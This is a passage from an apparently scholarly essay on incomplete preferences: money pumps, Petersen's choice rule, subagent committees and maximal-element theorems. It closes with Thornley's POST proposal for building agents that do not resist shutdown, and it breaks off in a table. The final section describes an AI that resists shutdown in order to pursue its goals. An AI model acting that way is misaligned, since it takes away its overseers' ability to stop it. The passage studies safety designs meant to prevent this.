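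This policy requires memory but no planning, so it doesn't guarantee the gain in the second tree. A foundation that does not look ahead can keep x without realising that it could have obtained x⁺. To guarantee the gain, it would have to compare complete sequences of trades and rule out any that leads to a worse outcome than another available sequence.

A resolute agent does this at the start, when it picks an undominated plan, and then carries the plan out. In the first tree, the plan to keep x dominates the plan to make both swaps, so the agent ends up with x or y. Resolute choice is less demanding for the foundation here than it was for the maximin agent that saw how a coin landed. That agent had to follow its plan against its preferences at the time, while the foundation only has to choose one of two options between which it has no preference.

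The algorithms of Kikuti and colleagues are a middle case. They work backwards from the last choice, keep every continuation that the chosen rule permits, and compare the complete plans at the first choice. On the first tree, under maximality, they would keep both y and x⁻ until the first choice and reject x⁻ there. But this comparison protects an agent only if the agent remembers the result, because a foundation that accepted the school and then applied maximality afresh could still take x⁻.

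Gustafsson considers a similar way out, in which the agent at the second choice assumes that its first choice was rational. It must then keep y, because the first swap would have been a mistake if it led to x⁻. He rejects this because he thinks the agent has no reason at the second choice to care whether the first was rational. He seems right about regret, since refusing x⁻ does not bring back x. But the foundation has no preference that would decide the second choice, so it loses nothing by letting its history decide. Thornley also points out that people who design an artificial agent need to know only whether it can make a plan and stick to it, not whether philosophers would call it rational for doing so.

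### Petersen's rule

Petersen turns this idea into a choice rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. It permits a plan at a given point if the plan passes two tests.

- The plan is strongly maximal among the plans still available, in Bradley's sense.
- The agent does not prefer to it any strongly maximal plan that was available earlier.

For the foundation, whose preferences are transitive, the first test is just maximality. After the first swap, the plan to take x⁻ passes the first test but fails the second, because the foundation could earlier have planned to keep x. The second test applies only to options that pass the first, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences. Unlike a resolute agent, it may make a new plan at every step.

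The rule also handles Gustafsson's forcing pump. The second test rules out y⁻ at the fourth offer because y was available at the third, and it rules out x⁻ and x⁻⁻ because x is available throughout. The foundation may therefore keep x or accept y. The rule gets this result by rejecting separability.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing money pump works on it, and opportunistic if no non-forcing pump does. An opportunistic agent neither accepts a sure loss nor passes up a sure gain. His results cover several settings, each with its own assumptions.

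| Setting | Assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Known tree, no chance events, agent looks one step ahead | Suzumura consistent preferences, strong maximality alone | Unexploitable |
| Known tree, no chance events, agent replans at each step | Suzumura consistent preferences | Opportunistic |
| Chance events, agent replans at each step | Preferences between plans stay the same; a plan's value averages over chance events; their probabilities don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | The agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans |
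| Chance events, agent works backwards from the last choice | The same, without the condition on probabilities | The agent's later choices agree with its earlier plans |

The first result holds because a pump can force an agent that looks one step ahead only through swaps it strictly prefers. If a series of such swaps ended in a loss, the agent's strict preferences would form a cycle, which Suzumura consistency rules out. The other results prove more, but they also require the agent to know the tree. Petersen further assumes that there are finitely many plans and that the agent's beliefs are precise. This leaves out agents whose gaps come from undecided beliefs, such as the one that paid not to see a coin. The theorems therefore apply more directly to the foundation, which is torn between tastes, than to someone unsure of a probability.

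### Whether past choices complete the preferences

Under a rule that uses past choices to break ties, each option the agent turns down restricts what it may take later. After enough choices, it might act as if its preferences were complete. Petersen calls this trammelling.

An example from the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* shows how one choice can constrain the next. Suppose the foundation makes two grants and adds their scores. In the first year it chooses between x, with scores (10, 0), and y⁺, with scores (1, 11). In the second year it chooses between x⁺, with scores (11, 1), and y, with scores (0, 10).

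| First grant | Second grant | Total scores |
|---|---|---|
| x | x⁺ | (21, 1) |
| x | y | (10, 10) |
| y⁺ | x⁺ | (12, 12) |
| y⁺ | y | (1, 21) |

Both choices involve a gap, but funding x and then y is dominated by funding y⁺ and then x⁺. So if the foundation funds x, it must fund x⁺ the following year, as though it preferred x⁺ to y.

Choosing x over y⁺ makes sense only if health has a weight of at least 0.55, and choosing y over x⁺ only if it has a weight of at most 0.45, so no single weight fits both choices. More grants make the constraint tighter. Suppose the foundation gives up two points of health for a point of education in one year, and refuses to give up one point of health for the same gain in another. Reversing both decisions would gain a point of health at no cost to education. To avoid such losses, the foundation must trade health against education at roughly the same rate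 every year, which is how an agent with one utility function behaves.

Petersen doesn't count this as trammelling when the agent knows the tree. At the start, the foundation was permitted to pick any of several plans, and if offered the same tree again, it might fund schools. An observer who sees a mule walking towards hay can predict that it will reach the hay, but this doesn't show that the mule preferred hay to water.

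Wentworth replied that this only moves the completion to the beginning. The agent picks a permitted plan and from then on behaves as if it had the complete preferences that fit the plan. Both descriptions seem accurate, and which one matters depends on why the agent has gaps. Having several permitted plans at the start is enough if the aim is to avoid losses without pretending to know how health compares with education, but not if the designers want the gap to show in everything the agent does. Negotiation between subagents, the subject of the next section, raises the same worry.

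When the agent does not know the whole tree, Petersen agrees that trammelling can occur. Suppose the foundation takes y, thinking that its only choice is between x and y, and then learns that it may swap y for x⁻. An extended version of his rule, which covers the old and new trees together, forbids the swap because x was once available. The foundation must keep y, although it has a preference gap between y and x⁻.

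Petersen proves two limits on this effect for trees without chance events. If the newly discovered part of the tree contains no new outcomes, nothing is trammelled. If it does contain new outcomes, the agent can still choose freely between at least as many options as there are comparability classes. A comparability class is a set of options that the agent can rank against one another but not against anything outside the set. The intuition is that turning down an option rules out only worse options in its own class, so the best option in each class remains permitted.

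This second limit requires comparability to be transitive, meaning that if the agent can compare v with w and w with t, it can compare v with t. The foundation violates this condition because it can compare x with a project scoring (12, 12), and that project with y, but can't compare x with y. Any local gap violates it too, since a large enough improvement to one option produces something the agent can compare with both. The result therefore protects global gaps like those Thornley proposes, provided the agent can rank all the options on each side, but it does not protect the foundation. Suppose the foundation takes a project scoring (20, 5) and turns down the one scoring (12, 12), which is better than both x and y. That single refusal rules out options on both sides of the gap.

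## A committee whose members each hold a veto

A committee whose members can each veto a change follows the status quo rule, under which the foundation missed the gain from x to x⁺. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), John Wentworth proposed such a committee as a general model of agents with preference gaps. Each member is a subagent with its own utility function, and the committee leaves its current state only when the move lowers no member's utility. The agent in his example prefers pepperoni or mushroom pizza to plain cheese and likes both toppings together even more, but it will not swap one single topping for the other. Two members produce this behaviour if one cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms.

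Thornley takes a preference gap to mean that the agent sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, while Wentworth takes it to mean that the agent always keeps what it has. Wentworth had financial markets in mind. Traders make any exchange that leaves none of them worse off, but no trader will give wealth to another, so gifts never change the distribution of wealth. That distribution affects what the market will buy and sell later, so an observer who sees only the total holdings would think that the market's preferences depend on its history.

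### Why some committee always fits

For any transitive preferences over finitely many options, whatever their gaps, there is a set of complete rankings such that the agent prefers one option to another exactly when every ranking places it higher. The proof has two steps, and for simplicity we can assume that the agent is never indifferent between two options.

Edward Szpilrajn published the first step in 1930. Suppose there is a gap between v and w. We add a preference for v over w, along with every preference that then follows by transitivity. This could create a cycle only if the original preferences already led from w to v, but then the agent would have preferred w to v and there would have been no gap. We repeat this until no gaps remain, which gives a complete ranking that keeps all the original preferences.

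The second step comes from *Partially Ordered Sets* (Dushnik and Miller, 1941). For each gap between v and w, we take one completed ranking that puts v above w and another that puts w above v. All the rankings agree wherever the agent has a preference, and at least two disagree wherever it has a gap. Numbering each ranking from the bottom up gives each committee member a utility function. *Intersection Quasi-Orderings* (Bossert, 1999) shows how to include indifference by merging options that the agent finds equally good, then applying the same theorem.

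The four options x, x⁻, y and z have five gaps, so this recipe gives up to ten rankings, but two are enough.

| Member | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health | x | x⁻ | z | y |
| Education | y | z | x | x⁻ |

Both members put x above x⁻, and they disagree about every other pair. These are just the foundation's rankings by its two scores.

Other committees have the same preferences, though. Dushnik and Miller prove that two rankings are enough exactly when some completion never places an option between two ranked options if it has a gap with both. Here, that means keeping x and x⁻ next to each other. The first member can rank the three projects in any order, as long as the second member ranks them in the opposite order without reversing x and x⁻. For example, one member could rank the options z, x, x⁻, y and the other y, x, x⁻, z. Maximality permits the same projects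 for both committees because it depends only on their shared preferences. A rule that funds some member's favourite would permit x and y for the original committee, but y and z for this one.

Dushnik and Miller call the smallest number of rankings that can reproduce an order its dimension, and they show that it can be any number. Suppose a pizzeria has ten toppings and sells each topping alone and each combination of nine. A customer prefers a combination to any single topping it includes, and has no other preferences. She has a gap between olives alone and everything but olives, so some committee member must rank olives alone higher. Likewise, some member must rank mushrooms alone above everything but mushrooms. No member can do both, because every member must also rank everything but olives above mushrooms alone, and everything but mushrooms above olives alone, which would make the ranking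 circular. The same argument applies to any two toppings, so the committee needs at least ten members, and ten are enough.

*Partial Orders of Dimension 2, Interval Orders, and Interval Graphs* (Baker, Fishburn and Roberts, 1970) studies the case of two rankings as a generalisation of the single utility function. Fast tests exist for whether two rankings are enough, but Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1982 that testing for three, or for any larger fixed number, is NP-complete, so nobody expects to find a fast method that always works.

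The theorem gives a committee for any transitive preferences, so finding a committee that fits an agent is no evidence that the agent has parts that negotiate. The theorem also does not cover lotteries. If the nurses scored (6, 6) instead of (4, 4), both members would rank the four options as before, but they would prefer the nurses to a fair coin toss between the clinic and the school. Wentworth conjectured that a committee of members with probabilities as well as utilities could represent agents facing uncertainty, and he left this as an open problem. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok had already solved a simpler version, in which the probabilities are known. They showed in 2004 that a set of utility functions, each ranking lotteries by expected utility, can represent any preferences over lotteries that satisfy the standard axioms apart from completeness.

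### Three ways for a committee to choose

A committee of this kind could follow at least three procedures. It could start from a status quo and let any member veto a move away from it. It could choose any Pareto-efficient option, meaning one for which any alternative that is better for one member is worse for another. Or it could give each member's utility a weight and choose an option with the highest weighted sum. These correspond respectively to the status quo rule, maximality and E-admissibility for a utility set that contains every weighted average of the members' functions.

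The three procedures treat the nurses' project differently. The table shows what the foundation may end up with when it can fund x, y or z and starts with x, z, or z⁻, the worse version of the nurses' project, which scores (3, 3).

| Procedure | Starting from x | Starting from z | Starting from z⁻ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto over moves | x | z | z |
| Any efficient option | x, y or z | x, y or z | x, y or z |
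| Highest weighted sum | x or y | x or y | x or y |

A committee with vetoes that starts from z⁻ must fund the nurses once someone proposes them, because the health member would be worse off with the school and veto it, and the education member would do the same with the clinic. A committee that maximises a weighted sum can never fund the nurses, because they don't come first at any weights. If a coin toss between x and y is allowed, z is no longer efficient, but a committee that starts with z would then approve the toss.

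The first two procedures are easy to confuse because they allow the same outcomes once we consider every possible starting point. If every option comes up for a vote, a committee with vetoes always ends with an efficient option, and it can end with any efficient option because it never leaves one it starts with. An observer who did not know the status quo would therefore think that the committee was following maximality. When the committee starts with nothing, which scores (0, 0), all three projects are improvements. The committee approves the first project proposed and then vetoes the other two, so whoever sets the agenda decides the outcome.

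### Giving up the veto in advance

Wentworth later changed his mind about whether such committees would last. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that the members would do better by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes.

Suppose one member of the foundation's board cares only about health and another only about education. They expect a single offer, equally likely to change their scores by (3, −1) or by (−1, 3). If either vetoes it, they stay at (0, 0). The education member would veto the first offer and the health member the second, so neither would be accepted. But if both promise beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1.

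Let w be the weight on health and 1 − w the weight on education. The first offer raises the weighted sum if w is above 1/4, and the second raises it if w is below 3/4. A board that accepts both offers therefore acts as if it had one utility function, with w between 1/4 and 3/4. The same reasoning applies to any number of possible offers. If the members can randomise, every efficient contract maximises the weighted sum for some weights, for the same reason that adding lotteries makes maximality and E-admissibility agree. So members who bargain to an efficient contract end up following the third procedure instead of the first.

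If the first offer arrives with probability q, a contract to accept either offer gives the health member an expected gain of 4q − 1 and the education member 3 − 4q. Both are positive only if q is between 1/4 and 3/4. At q = 0.9, the education member would expect to lose 0.6 and should refuse to sign. They can both gain by promising to accept the second offer whenever it arrives but the first only one time in nine. They then accept each offer a tenth of the time, and each expects to gain 0.2. Some contract of this kind benefits both members as long as each offer has a positive probability.

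There are usually many such contracts. Splitting the gains equally means treating a point of health as worth a point of education, which the board could not agree on. John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two gains, does not need a common scale. Under this solution, when q = 0.9, the members accept the first offer about 19% of the time, so the health member gains 0.4 and the education member about 0.13. Wentworth and Lorell leave the choice of contract open and assume only that bargaining does not break down.

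### Mushroom into pepperoni

In their own example, two friends, John and David, share a pizza. They start with cheese and get three offers to swap it for a randomly chosen pizza. Either friend can veto a swap. If each offer is equally likely to be any of the four better toppings, there are 64 equally likely sequences of offers. The last two columns show how many of these sequences end with each topping.

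| Topping | David's utility | John's utility | With vetoes | With the contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 37 | 37 |

John vetoes swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. Under the contract, John gives up this veto. When they sign, they also draw a random number that, with probability 2/3, commits David to giving up his. The figures in the last column are averages over this draw.

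If David always gave up his veto, the number of sequences ending in anchovy would fall from 9 to 7, and if he never did, it would rise to 13. Giving it up with probability 2/3 keeps the number at 9 on average. The only net effect is to turn three mushroom pizzas into pepperoni, which both friends prefer. The same method works whenever an agent prefers one option to another and has a gap between each of them and a third, provided that offers to move into and out of the third option come up.

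This contract needs weaker assumptions than the one about health and education. It improves the chances of a better topping and leaves the other chances unchanged, so anyone who accepts stochastic dominance should prefer it. The health and education contract replaces a certain (0, 0) with an even chance of (3, −1) or (−1, 3), and the board prefers neither of these to (0, 0). That contract is better only because each member judges it by expected utility. A member who judged it by the worst case would compare −1 with 0 and refuse to sign. Anyone who accepts Negative Dominance must also deny that the board as a whole prefers it.

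Even the pizza contract has a drawback that the totals don't show. The contract doesn't turn a mushroom pizza into a pepperoni one in any of the 64 sequences. It turns mushroom into anchovy in some sequences and anchovy into pepperoni in others, and when David keeps his veto, it turns pepperoni into anchovy in one. Each of these changes is across a preference gap. The committee could therefore refuse the contract under Statewise Maximality, which is Francis and Gustafsson's name for the view that permits choosing either of Hare's lotteries. Their argument against that view is also an argument for signing the contract.

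### What the argument leaves standing

Wentworth and Lorell distinguish strong from weak incompleteness. An agent's preferences are strongly incomplete if it prefers some option B to another option A, but has no preference between some third option C and either of them. The small-improvement test reveals this kind of preference gap by sweetening or souring an option. Only weak incompleteness, in which no such C exists, survives the argument.

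Weak incompleteness amounts to indifference. If an agent's preferences are only weakly incomplete, and it has no preference between A and C or between C and B, then it has none between A and B, because a preference there would make its preferences strongly incomplete. Lacking a preference is therefore transitive, so we can sort the options into groups with no preferences inside them. Any two groups are ranked, and numbering them in order gives a utility function. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, since the agent can always gain by completing them further. For proposals like Thornley's, they infer that either preference gaps can't be used to make artificial agents safe, or someone has to find a way around the argument.

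The argument requires contracts that the members can enforce, because once the offer of (3, −1) arrives, the education member loses a point by keeping the promise and would rather veto it. It also requires the members to agree about the odds. Suppose the health member thinks the first offer has a 20% chance of arriving and the education member thinks it has an 80% chance, so each thinks the offer that hurts them is more likely. Promising to accept either offer then gives each member an expected loss of 0.2, and no randomised contract of this kind attracts both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that members with different beliefs might use bets or insurance instead. For example, if the member who gains from an offer can give one point to the other, the offers become (2, 0) and (0, 2), and nobody would veto either.

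Economists mostly deny that a market behaves like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell reply that if economists are right, a third party could get rich by arranging the missing contracts and keeping a share of the gains. The absence of such profits could mean that markets are closer to having one utility function than economists think, or equally that the contracts are too expensive to write and enforce. *Crystal Healing* (2023), drafted before Wentworth and Lorell published, covers the broader question of how agents, and things that only partly qualify as agents, combine into larger agents.

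### Replies on behalf of agents with gaps

The friends in the pizza example think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they vote. A friend who thought ahead while voting might accept a mushroom pizza in the hope of swapping it for sausage later. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge this and suggest two remedies. Members could vote according to what each pizza is worth given likely future offers. Those values change with time and information, so the contract would have to be a policy instead of a fixed ranking. Alternatively, a designer, evolution or a training process could give agents that don't think ahead preferences that already account for future offers.

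Thornley replies that an agent that looks ahead can see that swapping x for y leads to x⁺, and can plan to make both swaps without completing its preferences. An agent that doesn't look ahead never learns that it missed x⁺, so the loss gives it no reason to change. A designer could look ahead on the agent's behalf and fill its preference gaps, but a designer who wants the gaps can leave them. Thornley grants that training might fill them anyway, which is a separate problem from whether gaps are irrational.

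Thornley also doubts that filling the gaps always helps. Suppose the foundation is equally likely to face either of two trees. In one, it can swap x for y and then y for x⁺. In the other, it can swap y for x and then x for y⁺. If it chooses x over y with probability p in both trees, it misses a gain with probability ½p + ½(1 − p) = ½, so committing to one project doesn't reduce the chance of a miss. But this assumes that its choice doesn't depend on what it already has. A committee with vetoes keeps what it has and misses the gain in both trees. A contract that ranked x⁺ above y and y above x would get it x⁺ in the first tree and leave it no worse off in the second, so Thornley's example doesn't justify the veto. A foundation that looks ahead does better still, since it can get x⁺ in the first tree and y⁺ in the second.

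Looking ahead also works for the two offers to the board. A single agent with the board's preferences has four plans.

| Plan | Expected change in health | Expected change in education |
|---|---|---|
| Accept either offer | 1 | 1 |
| Accept only (3, −1) | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only (−1, 3) | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Decline both | 0 | 0 |

Only the last plan is dominated, so an agent that applies maximality to plans may follow any of the other three. It has to remember which one it chose, because otherwise it could decline whichever offer arrived and so follow the dominated plan.

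When the board's offer arrives, one member wants to break the contract. Like a resolute foundation dealing with the contractor, the single agent has no preference against keeping to its plan, so it needs no enforcement. The committee is a good model of which moves an agent with gaps prefers, but it adds a conflict of interest that the agent need not have.

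## Menus with infinitely many options

Suppose an agent can take any amount of money below 1 and prefers more to less. For any amount m on the menu, (m + 1)/2 is larger and also on the menu, so every option is dominated and maximality permits nothing. E-admissibility permits nothing either, because the agent's one utility function has no maximum on this menu. The problem comes from the infinite menu rather than from preference gaps, since the agent's preferences are complete. The earlier arguments that maximality always permits some option and satisfies path independence relied on finite menus.

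### When an undominated option exists

A relation leaves an undominated option on every finite menu exactly when it is acyclic. Sen showed that acyclicity is sufficient. It is also necessary, because if an agent's strict preferences form a cycle, the menu of options in that cycle has no undominated option. Nishimura and Ok (2022) accordingly treat any acyclic relation on a finite set as a preference relation in *A class of dissimilarity semimetrics for preference relations*.

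Infinite menus need two further conditions. A set of options is open if, for each option in it, all sufficiently similar options on the menu are in it too. A menu is compact if, whenever a collection of open sets covers it, finitely many of those sets also cover it. When each option is a point with finitely many scores, compactness means that the scores are bounded and the menu includes its boundary points.

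By the Bergstrom–Walker theorem, every nonempty compact menu has an undominated option if the agent's strict preferences are acyclic and, for each option, the set of worse options is open. T. C. Bergstrom published his proof in 1975 in *Maximal elements of Acyclic Relations on Compact Sets*, and Walker's paper followed in 1977.

To prove it, suppose a compact menu had no undominated option. Every option would then be worse than some other, so the sets "options worse than y", one for each y on the menu, would together cover it. Since these sets are open and the menu is compact, finitely many of them, say those for y₁ to yₙ, would also cover it. But y₁ to yₙ form a finite menu, so by acyclicity at least one of them is not worse than any of the others. That option lies in none of the n sets, which contradicts their covering the menu.

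The menu of all amounts below 1 is not compact. For each amount m on the menu, the amounts worse than m are those below m, which form an open set. Together these sets cover the menu, but any finite number of them covers only the amounts below the largest m, so the proof fails at the step that needs a finite cover.

Without openness, the theorem can fail even on a compact menu. *On the existence of undominated elements of acyclic relations* (Salonen and Vartiainen, 2010) gives an example in which the options are the points on a circle of radius 1. The only point the agent prefers to a given point is the one a distance of 1 clockwise along the circle, so every point is dominated. The preferences are still acyclic, because n steps cover a distance of n, and no positive whole number is a multiple of the circumference, 2π. The set of options worse than a given point contains only one point, so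 it is not open.

### Closed sets and Zorn's lemma

The theorem does not cover the foundation that weighs health against education. The foundation prefers its clinic, with scores (10, 0), to a project with scores (10, −1), but has a preference gap between the clinic and a project with scores (10.01, −1). If the menu contains projects that close together, the options worse than the clinic do not form an open set.

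A theorem that Alexander Doniphan Wallace proved in 1945 does cover it. If an agent's weak preferences are reflexive and transitive, and the options at least as good as any given option form a closed set (one that includes its own edges), then every nonempty compact menu has an undominated option. The foundation satisfies the closed-set condition, because the projects at least as good as the clinic are those with at least 10 for health and at least 0 for education. So does any agent whose utility functions are all continuous.

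The usual proof relies on Zorn's lemma, stated in *Extension of Zorn's lemma to arbitrary binary relations* (2022), that a partially ordered set has a maximal element if every chain in it has an upper bound. A chain is a set in which any two members are ranked. To prove a version of Wallace's theorem, Troffaes takes any chain in a compact menu and, for each member, the set of options at least as good as it. Any finite number of these sets share an option, the best of the chain members that define them. Because the sets are closed and the menu is compact, all of the sets share an option. That option is at least as good as everything in the chain, so by Zorn's lemma the menu has an undominated option.

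Transitivity is essential here. The circle is compact, and for each point, the set of options at least as good as it is closed, since it contains only that point and the one it loses to. But the preferences are not transitive, and every point is dominated.

The two theorems are closely related. Call the set of options preferred to v its better set, and suppose again that the options worse than any given option form an open set. If some z is preferred to v but not to y, then z is also preferred to every option close enough to v, so the better sets of those options aren't contained in y's either. The options whose better sets are contained in y's therefore form a closed set. Because containment is transitive, Wallace's theorem gives an option v such that no other option's better set is a proper subset of v's. If strict preferences are transitive, v must be undominated. If some z were preferred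 to v, z's better set would be contained in v's but would not include z, so it would be a proper subset of v's.

Quartieri (2021), in *Existence of maximals via right traces*, uses this idea to derive both theorems from one condition, then weakens that condition until it is both necessary and sufficient for every compact menu to have an undominated option. Duggan, in *General conditions for existence of maximal elements via the uncovered set*, notes that the topological conditions alone guarantee an option with a minimal better set, whatever the agent's preferences. Rationality conditions are needed only to show that this better set is empty. On the circle, every better set contains one point, so all of them are minimal and none is empty.

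Other generalisations relax openness or compactness. One condition listed by Zuanon (2009), in *A Note on Maximal Elements for Acyclic Binary Relations*, requires openness only for the set of options ranked below a given option by a chain of preferences. Salonen and Vartiainen need no topology when each option is beaten by only finitely many others. Such an acyclic relation has an undominated option exactly when there is some starting point from which every endless series of improvements contains a shortcut, meaning that one member is beaten by a later member other than the next. On the circle, no such series contains a shortcut.

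A menu that isn't compact can also have an undominated option if a single option beats everything outside a compact part of the menu. If strict preference is transitive and the set of options worse than any given option is open, some option in the compact part is undominated within that part. No outside option beats it either, because the single option beats every outside option and would then, by transitivity, beat the undominated one too. *Maximal elements over non compact subsets of linear topological spaces* proves a related result that assumes convexity instead of acyclicity.

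### What E-admissibility needs

E-admissibility permits at least one option whenever some function in the utility set has a maximum on the menu. If the menu is compact and the functions are continuous, every function has one. No ordering argument is needed, because each function can be considered separately.

For choice under sets of probabilities, Troffaes gives a condition that guarantees a permitted option under all the rules he compares. The available bets' payoffs must form a compact set, where two bets are close if their payoffs are close in every state and the highest expected size of the difference is small. If there are finitely many states, the set only needs to be bounded and contain its boundary. Some bet then has the highest possible expected payoff, so it is a maximax choice. By the nesting proof, that bet is also E-admissible, undominated and safe from interval dominance.

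When a menu is not compact, maximality can permit every option while E-admissibility permits none. Suppose the foundation must divide a budget, giving a share t to health and the rest to education, with something for each. The health score is t and the education score is (1 − t)², so education gains more from each extra pound the more it already has. Raising one score always lowers the other, so every division is undominated and maximality permits them all. But any weighted average of the two scores is highest when t is 0 or 1, and the menu excludes those divisions, so none of the available divisions is E-admissible. If the foundation could also give everything to one cause, E-admissibility would permit only those two divisions.

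If the foundation can also choose lotteries over divisions, the two rules agree, but only because neither permits anything. A lottery between two very unequal divisions can come arbitrarily close to an even chance of (1, 0) and (0, 1) but can never reach it, so every lottery is dominated by a slightly better one.

Ties can produce the opposite disagreement. If every option scores 10 for health and there is an option for every education score below 1, all the options are tied for best on health. E-admissibility permits them all if dominated options aren't removed first, while maximality permits none.

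### A class of options with no best member

The existence theorems guarantee only that some option is undominated, which may not be enough. Suppose the agent can take any amount below 1 or a different kind of option, w, and has a preference gap between w and each of those amounts. Each amount is dominated by a higher one, but nothing dominates w, so maximality permits only w.

This breaks path independence, which maximality satisfies on finite menus when preferences are transitive. Let one part of the menu contain the amounts up to 0.5 and the other contain the rest.

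| Menu | Maximality permits |
|---|---|
| Amounts up to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Amounts between 0.5 and 1, and w | w |
| The two winners, 0.5 and w | 0.5, w |
| The whole menu at once | w |

An agent that chooses in two stages may end up with 0.5, an amount it would reject if it chose from the whole menu at once. Every amount that beats 0.5 is eliminated in the first stage by a still higher amount, so none is left to eliminate 0.5 in the second.

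The menu lacks the property that every dominated option is dominated by an undominated one. Maximality satisfies Aizerman's condition exactly when all menus have this property. If they do, the proof for finite menus still works, since it only requires a permitted option that dominates the rejected one. If some menu lacks the property, it has a dominated option that no permitted option dominates. That option becomes permissible when the menu is reduced to it and the permitted options. Since maximality always satisfies contraction consistency, it also satisfies path independence exactly when all menus have the property.

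The Bergstrom–Walker theorem does not guarantee this property. If we put w where the amount 1 would be, so that amounts close to 1 count as close to w, the menu becomes compact. The amounts below any given amount still form an open set, and nothing is worse than w. The theorem therefore applies, and it correctly implies that some option is undominated. But that option is w, and every amount still drops out. Wallace's condition fails because the amounts that are at least 0.5 get arbitrarily close to w, which is not at least as good as 0.5. When the condition holds, Troffaes obtains the property by applying the theorem to the options at least as good as a given one. An option that is undominated among those is undominated on the whole menu, since anything better would be among them too.

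Under maximality, an agent that is supposed to be neutral between two classes of options will always choose from the second if only the second has a best member. For example, the agents Thornley proposes lack preferences between trajectories of different lengths. If trajectories of one length could always be slightly improved while those of another had a best member, such an agent would choose the second length every time. On Thornley's definition, a reliable choice reveals a preference, so an observer would attribute to the agent the preference its designers meant to leave out. If neither class had a best member, maximality would permit none of the options.

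E-admissibility doesn't help. Suppose one function in the utility set ranks w above every amount and another ranks w below every amount. The first has its maximum at w and the second has no maximum, so only w is E-admissible.

A designer might reply that no real machine faces infinitely many options. If amounts come in whole hundredths, 0.99 is the best of them, and maximality permits both 0.99 and w. This reply works for any finite menu, however large. But a model with continuous quantities can then give the wrong prediction about the machine it describes, even if the continuous quantities are otherwise an excellent approximation.

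### Near-maximal choice

Most existing substitutes for undominated options address cycles. The Schwartz set, for example, consists of the undominated options and certain cycles that nothing outside them beats. The menu of all amounts below 1 contains neither, so its Schwartz set is empty. *Characterizing Von Neumann-Morgenstern Stable Sets in Infinite Sets* (2026) presents von Neumann–Morgenstern stable sets as an extension of maximality, but this menu has none. No member of a stable set may dominate another, and some member must dominate each option outside the set. A stable set here could therefore contain only one amount, which would not dominate the higher ones.

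A more promising repair is to tolerate small shortfalls. The rule fixes a small positive number ε and rejects an option only if some other option scores more than ε higher under every function in the utility set. With ε = 0.01, the agent may choose w or any amount from 0.99 up to 1. Quartieri uses a similar relation in a counterexample. With one exception, a number is better than another under that relation only if it is at least 1 higher, so among the numbers from 0 to 1 the relation rules out only 0.

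Near-maximal choice also restores path independence on any menu where the scores are bounded. Suppose the agent starts with a rejected option and keeps moving to an option that beats the current one by more than ε. Each move raises every score by more than ε, so the moves must eventually stop at a permitted option. That option also beats the starting one by more than ε, so the missing property holds.

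If the amounts had no upper limit, however, every amount would be worse than some other by more than ε, and the whole class would again be excluded. The agent could replace its utility for money with a bounded one, such as m/(1 + m), which ranks sure amounts in the same way, but this would change its preferences between lotteries.

The tolerance ε also adds information that the agent's preferences don't contain. Tripling the health scores would triple every lead in health, so each function needs its own tolerance in its own units. But the functions don't need a common scale, because the rule never compares scores from different functions.

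The main drawback of near-maximal choice is that it permits dominated options even when a best one is available. The rule resembles the threshold model for people who cannot notice small differences, except that here the agent notices them and ignores them. An agent with ε = 0.01 may swap an option of value 0.995 for one of value 0.99, and a hundred swaps that each lose 0.005 would take it down to 0.495.

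The agent could instead use ordinary maximality on menus that have the missing property, and near-maximal choice only on the others. It would then refuse each of these swaps, because a menu of two options always has the property. But this would violate contraction consistency, since the agent could choose 0.995 from all the amounts below 1 but not from a menu of 0.995 and 0.999. That seems the less serious problem, because the agent has to settle for an amount it could improve on only when choosing from the larger menu.

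## Allowing or resisting shutdown: which rule the designs need

An agent that cares only about paperclips will usually make more of them if nobody shuts it down, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. Designers could try to train agents that always do what people want, or agents that reliably dislike resisting shutdown. Thornley thinks training might not achieve either. His POST-Agents Proposal is to train agents for something simpler, which is supposed to keep even an agent that cares only about paperclips from resisting.

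A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and its length is the number of timesteps before shutdown. Under Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), the agent has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths. For example, a POST-agent that likes paperclips prefers a two-step life with 3 paperclips to a two-step life with 2. But it has no preference between a one-step life with 1 paperclip and a two-step life with 3, or even 3 million.

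If the agent were merely indifferent, a fourth paperclip would make it prefer the two-step life and give it a reason to resist shutdown. The proposal therefore needs global preference gaps, which no improvement can turn into a preference.

### From lives to lotteries

An agent in the real world can't be certain when shutdown will come, so it chooses between lotteries over trajectories. Thornley calls two lotteries same-length if they give positive probability to exactly the same trajectory lengths, even if the probabilities are very different. For example, resisting might bring shutdown after one step with probability 0.01 and after two steps with probability 0.99, while allowing shutdown reverses the two probabilities.

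Thornley argues that a competent agent will always be choosing between same-length lotteries. If the agent gave some length zero probability after taking an action, and it updates by conditioning, no later evidence could raise that probability. It might then accept a bet that would make it lose everything if its life had that length and gain nothing otherwise.

Under POST, an agent that saw allowing and resisting shutdown as two trajectories of different lengths would have no preference between them, and so would sometimes resist. If it sees them as same-length lotteries, POST leaves room for it to reliably choose to allow shutdown.

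We first need to extend POST to lotteries, so that the agent has preferences only between same-length lotteries. If two lotteries have no lengths in common, the agent has no preference between any trajectory in one and any trajectory in the other, so Negative Dominance rules out a preference between the lotteries. Lotteries that share some lengths but not all are harder. Thornley's argument uses six prospects and three equally likely states, for an agent that prefers more money to less when trajectories have the same length.

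| Prospect | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3, one step | $3, one step | $3, one step |
| B | $2, one step | $2, one step | $5, two steps |
| C | $1, one step | $4, two steps | $4, two steps |
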